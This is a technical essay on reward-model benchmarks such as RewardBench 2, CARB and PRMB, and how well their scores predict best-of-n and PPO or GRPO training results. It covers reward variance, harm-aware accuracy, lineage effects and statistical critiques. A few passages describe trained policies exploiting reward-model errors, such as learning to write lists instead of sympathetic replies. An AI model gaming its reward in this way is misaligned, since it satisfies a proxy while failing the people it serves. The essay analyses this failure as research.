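The benchmark results also suggest that a data recipe that does well for one starting checkpoint is a sensible first choice for another. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu mix, the Skywork mix and both combined. For every starting checkpoint they tested with all three options, the combination led to higher scores than either mix alone. With Tulu 3 8B DPO, for example, the best reward models scored 62.0 when trained on the Tulu mix, 66.0 on the Skywork mix and 68.7 on both.

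But the experiment supports only half of the advice. It gives a good reason not to use the Llama-based checkpoints with a Tulu policy, but it doesn't show that copying a leader's recipe is better than using any other decent one, because the matched policies all performed about equally well. In this set-up, a developer who ignored the leaderboard and trained a reward model on the Tulu mix alone would have done just as well.

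Copying a reward model's training may also be impossible. The preference data for the current leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, isn't public, so developers who want to follow the advice have to look further down the leaderboard for a model with public data and settings, such as one of those Ai2 trained for this project.

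## Why picking a response and training a policy ask different things of a reward model

The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could do best in best-of-16 sampling and still do badly in PPO because the two uses rely on different properties of the scores. Best-of-n sampling needs the best response to score highest. PPO also needs the scores to be far enough apart and to stay accurate as the policy's responses change.

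### Order and spacing

Suppose two reward models score the same four responses to a prompt:

| Reward model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.175 |
| Narrow | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.000125 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean score. Both reward models rank the responses identically, so they do equally well on the benchmark and in best-of-4 sampling, but the wide model's variance is 1,400 times as large.

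The difference matters in PPO because each update depends on how far a response's score is above or below the average. In the simplest version, every response $y$ has its own adjustable weight $\theta_y$, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. One update with step size $\eta$ then changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta_y = \eta \, \pi(y) \, \big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the policy's responses. If all four responses start at 25% and $\eta = 1$, one update raises the probability of response 1 to 29.6% with the wide model and to 25.1% with the narrow one. The narrow model would need around 45 updates to get as far. PPO estimates these changes from samples and clips large ones, but it uses the same gap between a response's score and the average.

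A developer could remove this difference by multiplying the narrow model's scores by 37. But the same multiplier applies to every prompt and response, so it doesn't help if a reward model spreads its scores widely on most text and bunches them together on one policy's responses.

### How far each method can move

Best-of-n sampling can only return responses that the original policy wrote. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular response, best-of-16 sampling has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of returning it, however highly the reward model scores it.

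The KL divergence gives a similar limit for the responses as a whole. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses, it has the density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence from the original policy is

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

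For best-of-16 sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Ties between scores can only lower it. Even with 500 responses per prompt, the divergence is only about 5.2 nats.

PPO has no such ceiling, only a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With β = 0.05, the penalty for moving 1.84 nats is 0.09 points of reward. A policy that gains one point of reward can move up to 20 nats before the penalty cancels the gain. A short run may stop long before that, but the policy can still end up writing text that it would almost never have produced at the start and that the benchmark's fixed responses don't cover.

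Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that as the policy improves, its responses drift away from the data the reward model was trained on. The scores then become less reliable on the policy's current responses, where they matter most. To correct this, they keep training the reward model on the policy's latest responses, treating a response as a good example if it scores clearly above the expected score for its prompt and as a bad one if it scores clearly below.

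This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, from 76.0 to 77.3. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.68% to 54.24%. The gains are modest. The labels come from the reward model's own scores, so it's unclear how well the method can correct the reward model's consistent mistakes.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out how the spacing of scores limits the speed of training. The researchers, from Princeton University, define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a given policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. They prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the policy's average reward by a set amount is at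 least

$$t \;\geq\; c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The expression in the large brackets is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $c$ depends on other features of the set-up, such as the size of the increase, the KL penalty and the maximum response length. Because the exponent is −1/3, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For the wide and narrow reward models above, the factor of 1,400 makes it about 11 times as long. The limit applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's scores.

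An earlier result showed that the gradient, which determines how the algorithm changes the weights, shrinks when reward variance is low. This doesn't prove that training is slow, because the gradient could start small and grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. Their result is only a lower limit on training time, so it guarantees that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast.

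Even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can give scores with arbitrarily low variance, so a policy can learn from it arbitrarily slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this by comparing two extreme reward models. One ranks all responses correctly but squeezes their scores into a tiny range. The other gives one good response a score of 1 and every other response a score near zero, with almost all of them in the wrong order.

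Suppose there are 100 responses, all equally likely at the start, and the response that scores 1 is the best of them. If the reward model ranks the other 99 in reverse order, it orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. It still works well for PPO training, because PPO quickly makes the one high-scoring response more likely. But it would do very poorly in best-of-16 sampling, because the best response appears among the 16 draws only about 15% of the time, and otherwise the reward model picks the worst of the 16. The squeezed reward model would pick the best of the 16 every time. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

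Rescaling would fix the squeezed reward model in this example, but not a version that gives a very high score to something the policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to everything else. Its scores span the full range, but the policy rarely writes responses whose scores differ much.

The proofs about accuracy assume the simplified policy described above, which has a separate weight for every response and is trained with exact gradients instead of samples. They show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. This doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually train policies slowly.

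### Testing this on real language models

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They treated scores from ArmoRM, the top-scoring reward model in the first RewardBench paper, as the true quality of each response. This let them measure exactly how much the policy improved, but only as scored by ArmoRM.

They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in how many of the prompts came with pairs of the policy's own responses. The remaining prompts came with responses by other models from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they measured the following:

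| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

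They then trained the policy three times with each reward model, using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method from the same family as PPO that uses less compute. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

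The policy learned much more slowly from the squeezed version of ArmoRM than from the less accurate reward models. Early in training, one of these less accurate models even improved true quality faster than ArmoRM itself. But in longer runs with a less accurate model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors.

The correlations need some caution because they cover only six reward models, one of them artificial. Among the five trained normally, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999 (calculated here from the published figures), so the experiment can't show which of the two made some of these models better for training a policy. Only the artificial model, whose rewards were squeezed together, separates the two factors. It shows that very low variance can hold back training even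 when accuracy is perfect.

The last column is the most worrying for anyone using RewardBench 2 because, like the benchmark, it shows accuracy on responses from a fixed set of other models. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses would come last of the five by that measure, even though it has the highest variance and is the most accurate on the text it will score during training.

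High variance may also help explain why the two lowest-scoring of the nine matched reward models trained on normal labels did so well in PPO. Both were trained at the highest learning rate. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between a chosen and a rejected response grows, so the higher learning rate may have spread out the scores they assign. But their policies average only half a point more than those of the other seven, which could easily be noise.

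### Why different policies suit different reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives one excellent response a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the policy writes the excellent response with probability $p$, the variance is $4p(1-p)$. This is 0.36 for a policy that writes the response 10% of the time and 0.0004 for one that writes it once in 10,000 attempts. Razin and colleagues use two reward models like this, each favouring a different excellent response, to prove that either one can be better for training, depending on the policy.

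They also tested the idea with several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families and four public reward models, whose scores on the first RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model improved true quality the most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest reward variance with every policy. The policies learned to raise its scores faster than any other reward model's, but because it was inaccurate, their true quality didn't rise to match. High variance therefore helps only if the reward model is accurate enough that raising its scores also raises true quality.

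In the RewardBench 2 paper, Malik and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are "the first to identify" the on-policy and off-policy factor, meaning the match between the policy and the reward model. Razin and colleagues had released their paper about three months earlier, in March 2025, with a proof and experiments showing that the best reward model depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues cite that paper only for its findings on variance.

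Malik and colleagues seem to be the first to point to the starting checkpoint and the training prompts as practical warning signs, though not the first to show that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy. In the main Princeton experiment, every trained reward model started from the policy's own checkpoint, so the experiment couldn't show whether starting from a different checkpoint matters. The experiment with public reward models varied many things at once, including size and training data.

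### Errors that help training but ruin selection

Standard accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors do no harm in training and others speed it up. Several of them also worked on the earlier Princeton paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They sort errors by their effect on the policy:

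| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn to write it |
| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one that is still below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
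| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless, if training is short enough |
| A mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful |

Reward model errors on text that is rare at the start of PPO are safe in a short run but can become important as training continues. In the proof, a response's score doesn't matter if its initial probability is below a threshold, and that threshold falls exponentially with training time. The fourth row is therefore compatible with the worry that PPO moves the policy towards unfamiliar text.

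The most surprising kind of reward model error is the one that helps training. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and 79 bad ones −1 each, the values Shang and colleagues use in simulations. Suppose also that the policy initially produces the mediocre response 20% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, which are invented numbers. If the reward model scores everything correctly, the update formula from earlier raises the mediocre response's weight about 17 times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces it more often. The best response becomes less likely at first, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre one for a very long time.

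Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. Nothing competes with the best response any more, so its probability rises from the start of training. But the same error makes best-of-16 sampling much worse, because the best response usually isn't among the 16 and the mediocre response now gets the same reward as the bad ones. If the reward model breaks ties at random, the average quality of the response it picks falls from 0.79 to −0.39.

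Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used GRPO, another relative of PPO, to train the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Giving a point only for following both could work better. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, but the right choice depends on what the policy can already do.

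### Adjusting accuracy for the policy

These results suggest a better way to score a benchmark item. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. Let $\bar{V}(x)$ be the average score that the reward model gives the policy's own responses to the prompt. With $y_c$ for the right response and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ for the wrong ones, the rule becomes:

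$$\text{item correct} \iff \max\{\,r(x,y_1),\; r(x,y_2),\; r(x,y_3)\,\} < \max\{\,r(x,y_c),\; \bar{V}(x)\,\}$$

For example, suppose the right response scores 2.2 and the best-scoring wrong one scores 2.7. The standard rule counts this as a failure. If the policy's own responses average 2.9, the harm-aware rule counts it as correct, because PPO would make a response scoring 2.7 less likely. If they average 1.0, it is still a failure. A reward model's harm-aware score is never lower than its standard score, and it can differ from one policy to another.

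To test the measure, Shang and colleagues chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used each one to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with one to three billion parameters each. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs. They trained the policies with RLOO and again used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true quality better than standard accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually sacrificed less of that improvement. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help. But even the better measure had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the improvement, and in some settings the correlation was negative. With 13 reward models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation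 of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about 18% of the time.

The researchers found these correlations by measuring accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive. A better scoring rule therefore can't fix the whole problem, because the benchmark's prompts and responses also differ from those in training. Shang and colleagues also suggest that any measure built on rankings may miss something that training depends on, because a ranking shows which response is better but not by how much.

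### What could cause the lineage effect

At least three things could explain why the Llama-based reward models did so badly with the Tulu policy. Neither Malik and colleagues nor the Princeton researchers tested any of these explanations on the 17 PPO runs.

Reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they were trained from. Malik and colleagues measured this by giving reward models 977 prompts with responses from eight language models and comparing the average rank each reward model gave to each language model. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and the same pattern held for the Llama and Qwen families. The preference remained among reward models with the same training data, although training on the Tulu mix also increased the preference for Tulu's responses.

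As in best-of-n sampling, a fixed bonus for all the policy's responses would make no difference in PPO, because it would raise the average score as much as each individual score. The preference matters only if it raises the scores of some of the policy's responses more than others. A Llama-based reward model might then push the policy towards wording typical of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This would have a limited effect in best-of-16 sampling, but it could build up over thousands of PPO updates.

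It is less clear why writing more like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would lower the policy's test results, since that model was too accurate to serve as the generator in the best-of-n experiment. Malik and colleagues could check whether this shift happened by calculating how likely each trained policy's responses are under the Llama and Tulu checkpoints.

A Llama-based reward model could rank Tulu responses well but give them all similar scores. It would then do well in best-of-16 sampling but barely move the policy in PPO, which matches the results. Repeating PPO with a weaker KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because the reward variance stays the same and the policy may still learn too slowly.

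The main problem with this explanation is that all three Llama-based reward models were trained on the Tulu mix, which includes responses from the policy. It isn't obvious why they would learn to spread those responses' scores less widely than a Tulu-based reward model trained on the same pairs. The explanation better fits the two Skywork-only reward models, which started from the right checkpoint but had no training pairs from this policy. In the Princeton experiment, reward variance was half as high without such pairs.

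This would be the easiest explanation to test. For the best-of-n experiment, Malik and colleagues already scored 16 responses per prompt from this same policy with each reward model. They would only need to put the scores on a common scale and calculate the variance for each prompt. If the variance were as high for the Llama-based reward models as for the others, that would be strong evidence against this explanation, although the result could differ on the PPO prompts.

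The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models can judge what Tulu 3 8B SFT writes before training, but not how well they judge what it writes later. As training changes the policy, they may become unreliable sooner than a reward model from the policy's own branch. However, the PPO results come from each run's best checkpoint, so to explain them, the errors would have had to dominate very early, before the policy could improve much.

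Researchers could test this by using saved checkpoints from these runs to generate 16 responses per prompt at several points in training, grading the responses, and measuring how often each reward model still picks a correct one. If the Llama-based reward models got worse at this during training while the matched ones did not, the problem would lie in how the Llama-based models handle the policy's new responses. If the Llama-based models kept picking well, low variance would become the more likely explanation.

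## What other groups found when they tested the link

Four studies from other research groups compared benchmark scores with practical results, using different policies, tests and training methods. Two of them include RewardBench 2. The other two cover benchmarks of cultural knowledge and personal preferences, so they can only show whether scores of this kind tend to predict results.

### Best-of-16 sampling on other tasks

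*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RewardBench 2 on counselling dialogue. The paper's own benchmark, also called PRMB, covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy. It has 118 cases of six sessions each, and the right answer is always what the counsellor in the case said. Language models wrote the wrong answers and were told to include a subtle fault that therapy clients have complained about, such as judging the client or not listening.

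To compare the two benchmarks, they had four small language models write 16 replies to each of a separate set of counselling prompts. Each reward model picked one reply per prompt. The researchers measured how closely the picks resembled the counsellor's own replies using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, and ranked the reward models by their average score across the four language models. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.633 with the RewardBench 2 ranking and 0.700 with the PRMB ranking.

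That is a respectable result for RewardBench 2, which has no counselling domain. PRMB had an advantage because it and the test both treat the counsellor's reply as the ideal. Similarity to that reply is also a crude measure of quality, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

The difference between the two benchmarks is too small to matter. Zhou and colleagues report p-values of 0.067 for RewardBench 2 and 0.036 for PRMB. These are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, the number of conventional reward models on the PRMB leaderboard. With nine models, both confidence intervals run from about zero to above 0.9. Swapping two neighbouring models in one benchmark's ranking could eliminate the difference.

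Individual reward models can also rank very differently on two benchmarks that have a decent overall correlation. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader, came 14th of 16 on PRMB, behind a model from the same series with only 0.6 billion parameters. Ai2's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model, which scores 11 points lower on RewardBench 2, came first. PRMB is another benchmark, so these differences don't show how well RewardBench 2 predicts practical results, but they are a good reason to test a reward model on the kind of text it will judge.

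*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger best-of-16 experiment, with 20 reward models and four policies. The experiment compared the paper's own benchmark, CARB, with M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench into other languages. It didn't test RewardBench 2. In CARB, reward models have to pick the one right response out of four on 8,576 prompts about cultural knowledge, values, safety and language.

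They measured the results on three multilingual tests, which gives 12 combinations of policy and test. CARB's Spearman correlations with the results ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 and averaged 0.66. M-RewardBench's ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 and averaged 0.27.

However, the published best-of-16 rankings differ between the CARB and M-RewardBench comparisons. They should be the same, because a reward model's performance in best-of-16 sampling doesn't depend on which benchmark the researchers compare it with. With the Mistral policy on a test called BLEnD, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks seventh in the CARB comparison and last in the M-RewardBench comparison.

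It isn't clear which set of results is correct. Recalculating the M-RewardBench correlations with the results from the CARB comparison raises their average to 0.49, which closes more than half of the gap. The M-RewardBench ranking also looks doubtful because it puts INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B 16th of 20. In another of the paper's tables, that model has the highest score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench among the four conventional reward models listed.

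### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward models in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO, as Malik and colleagues did. Its benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wants from an answer. The right response covers these points, while the wrong one avoids them but is otherwise nearly as good. The paper compares its benchmark with two earlier ones for personal preferences, but not with RewardBench 2.

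The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. A larger Qwen model graded its answers by checking whether they met the user's wishes. These are the scores for the six reward models, with the three topics averaged:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
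| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| *Policy with no reward model* | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The new benchmark's Spearman correlation is 0.257 with the best-of-16 results and 0.371 with the PPO results. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of 0.371 or higher about a quarter of the time, though Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong. The benchmark was furthest off on InternLM2-1.8B, which scored barely above chance but came second in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO training.

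The paper also reports a much more impressive figure, an NDCG of 0.918 for best-of-16 sampling. NDCG is a measure from search engine research that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six reward models and the weights used here, any ranking that puts the right model first gets at least 0.90, even if it lists the other five in reverse order. The figure mostly reflects the fact that InternLM2-7B came first in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in six.

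Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing out that each accuracy score is based on about a thousand examples per topic. This makes the scores for these six reward models fairly precise, but six models are too few to show how the benchmark would do with others.

Best-of-16 sampling and PPO rank the reward models very similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely less than 1% of the time. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, by contrast, the best-of-16 results were almost no help in predicting which of the nine decent matched reward models would do best in PPO.

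The difference probably has two causes. All six reward models come from different families than the Qwen policy, so none had the advantage of a shared lineage. Ma and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, so it did not limit how far the policies could drift during training. Two of the six policies ended up worse than before training, and the one trained with InternLM2-20B fell below 0.01 on two of the three topics. Differences this large are much easier to predict than the 1.2 points that separated the nine policies in the earlier experiment.

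### RewardBench 2 and judges that give the wrong reasons

Among outside studies that compare RewardBench 2 with other benchmarks, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests its link to training. The researchers studied judge models that read two responses, write down their reasons and pick the better one. They used these choices as the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with reinforcement learning.

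Two judges with similar accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced very different results when used to train policies. With each item split into three pairs and Ties left out, Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 87.9% of the pairs and RRM-32B on 88.5%. Rewards rose steadily for both policies during training, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

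Lai and colleagues attribute this to judges making the right choice for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a user is upset after a presentation went badly. One response is better because it is more sympathetic, and the judge picks it, but only because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

To measure the problem, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched them. Their fidelity score counts only correct choices with matching reasons:

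$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct choices with the wrong reasons})$$

Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses correctly. RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 20.1%, so their fidelity scores are 56.0 and 70.2, which are further apart than their label accuracies.

Across all the judges they used for training, Lai and colleagues report these Pearson correlations with the policy's average test result:

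| Source of the pairs | Label accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgments | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| Human preference part of PPE | 0.220 | 0.963 |

The contrast between label accuracy and the fidelity score depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. The published HelpSteer3 correlations are consistent with a sample of seven judges, namely RRM-32B and the six for which the paper lists detailed results. Among those six, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.81 with the policy's results, not far below the 0.90 for the fidelity score. For RewardBench 2, leaving out RRM-32B raises the correlation for label accuracy from 0.38 to 0.66.

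Two of the seven judges had also been trained to give reasons that match the references. They produced the best policies, so their training method seems to work. But they score highly on fidelity because they were trained for it, so the correlation is weaker evidence about other judges.

This experiment also doesn't quite test the usual RewardBench 2 score, because Lai and colleagues report accuracy on pairs, not on four-way items. A judge that is right on 88% of the pairs could be right on anywhere from 64% to 88% of the four-way items.

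Even so, the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B is a warning that a benchmark that checks only the final choice can miss a fault that training then makes worse. The fidelity score can't detect this fault in conventional reward models, because they output a number without reasons. Shang and colleagues also found that RewardBench 2 accuracy predicted training results poorly.

The results also support one explanation for why scores plateaued in the original PPO experiment, which is that its tests missed much of what a better reward model adds. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the six policies with detailed results scored between 57.1 and 60.3, all slightly below the 60.9 before training. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, their scores rose from 26.5 to between 46.6 and 60.2. The choice of reward model therefore made a difference of almost 14 points on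 Arena-Hard but only about three on GPQA.

### Seventeen reward models and the same Tulu policy

Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating the PPO experiment. They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. But their prompts were in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and GPT-4o rated the policies' answers to cultural questions from 1 to 10.

They also used a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's score with the rest of the group:

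$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_k)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, $k$ is the number of responses in the group, and $A_i$ determines how strongly the update favours that response. Dividing by the standard deviation largely removes differences in how widely reward models spread their scores. The variances of the wide and narrow reward models in the earlier example differed by a factor of 1,400, but under GRPO the top response gets an $A_i$ of 1.67 with the wide model and 1.34 with the narrow one.

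Zhang and colleagues found almost no link between M-RewardBench scores and the trained policies, but a strong one for CARB. The first column below recalculates these correlations from their published scores, and the second leaves out one reward model:

| Benchmark and test | All 17 | Without one reward model |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench and BLEnD | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| M-RewardBench and OMGEval | 0.20 | 0.48 |
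| CARB and BLEnD | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| CARB and OMGEval | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The missing reward model scores 31.04 on M-RewardBench, where random guessing would give about 50. It scores 65.66 on CARB, where guessing would give 25, and comes fifth. A reward model this good at one task is unlikely to be worse than chance at a similar one, so the low score may be an error. Without this model, M-RewardBench is a moderately useful guide.

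CARB still does better, and its correlation doesn't depend on a few very weak reward models. Leaving out the two with the lowest CARB scores only lowers the correlation with BLEnD from 0.83 to 0.80. This is good evidence that a benchmark can predict training results when its questions resemble the ones the developer cares about. The plateau that Malik and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable, even with the same policy.

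The 17 reward models here also differ much more than the nine in the original experiment. They come from several families and range from 3 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the nine all had 8 billion parameters and similar training. As a result, there are larger differences for a benchmark to detect.

### New evidence on lineage

The same runs provide a test that the original PPO experiment lacked. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, along with one that started from the policy's own checkpoint:

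| Starting point of the reward model | CARB score | BLEnD rating after GRPO | OMGEval rating after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 67.4 | 5.12 | 7.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 61.8 | 4.98 | 7.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.3 | 4.81 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6 | 4.41 | 6.42 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy itself | 62.1 | 4.27 | 6.24 |
| *Average of all 17* | 59.9 | 4.08 | 5.92 |

The results suggest that a reward model doesn't have to come from the policy's own branch. The Tulu-based one came from that branch but was only slightly better than average. The reward model based on the Llama base model has the same number of parameters as the Tulu-based one and almost the same CARB score, but it produced a better policy on both tests. The best policy came from a reward model on Meta's Instruct branch, the branch that did very badly in the original experiment.

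These results don't refute the lineage claim, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. The best reward model has 70 billion parameters, and its size may make up for a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the 8B Instruct reward models that failed in PPO, and they report only one training run per reward model. The Tulu-based reward model was probably not fully matched either, since Arabic, Chinese and Spanish prompts are unlikely to resemble its training data.

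The switch from PPO to GRPO may also matter. If the Llama-based reward models failed in PPO because their scores were too close together, GRPO would correct most of the problem by rescaling the scores for each prompt. Running GRPO with the 8B Instruct reward models from the original experiment would test this. If the policies then did as well as the matched ones, developers who use GRPO could worry less about lineage.

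A reward model's size also seemed to matter in the POLAR and Nemotron-Cascade results, but larger models aren't always better. InternLM2-7B beat InternLM2-20B in both uses in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and also in Frick and colleagues' earlier Chatbot Arena experiment. In the POLAR runs, the 20B version did better with three of the four policies, so even the order of two reward models from the same series can change with the policy and the test.

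### Why the new benchmark nearly always wins

All four studies introduce a new benchmark or measure, and in all four it predicts results better than the existing ones:

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | New measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 9 (inferred) | PRMB: 0.70 | RewardBench 2: 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best-of-16, average | 20 | CARB: 0.66 | M-RewardBench: 0.27 |
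| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO, tested on BLEnD | 17 | CARB: 0.83 | M-RewardBench: 0.15 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | Personalized RewardBench: 0.26 | Best of two others: 0.09 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | Personalized RewardBench: 0.37 | Best of two others: 0.14 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7 (inferred) | Fidelity on RewardBench 2: 0.92 | Label accuracy on RewardBench 2: 0.38 |

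Harm-aware accuracy also usually did better than standard accuracy in tests by Shang and colleagues, who proposed it. This is partly to be expected, because researchers have little reason to publish a new benchmark that does worse than the old one. With six to 20 reward models, luck can also affect the results a lot. A researcher who tries several tests or measures of agreement will often find one that favours the new benchmark, even without meaning to mislead.

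The experiments also tend to favour the new measure. Ma and colleagues graded the policies on the same questions that make up their benchmark. Zhang and colleagues took some of CARB's prompts and some of their GRPO training prompts from the same collection of cultural facts. In the counselling experiment, the benchmark and the test are based on the same idea of a good reply.

This similarity can help a developer. For someone building a counselling assistant, a test set made from the product's own prompts may well predict results better than a general benchmark. But a high correlation on such a test set doesn't show that it would also be the better benchmark for a different product.

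Malik and colleagues are a partial exception to the pattern, because they published PPO results that reflect poorly on their own benchmark, along with scores on other benchmarks that let readers check the comparison. A group with no benchmark of its own could test all these measures more fairly by choosing the reward models, policies and tests before seeing any scores. It could then repeatedly leave out a few reward models at random and recalculate every correlation to see whether the same benchmark kept ranking first.
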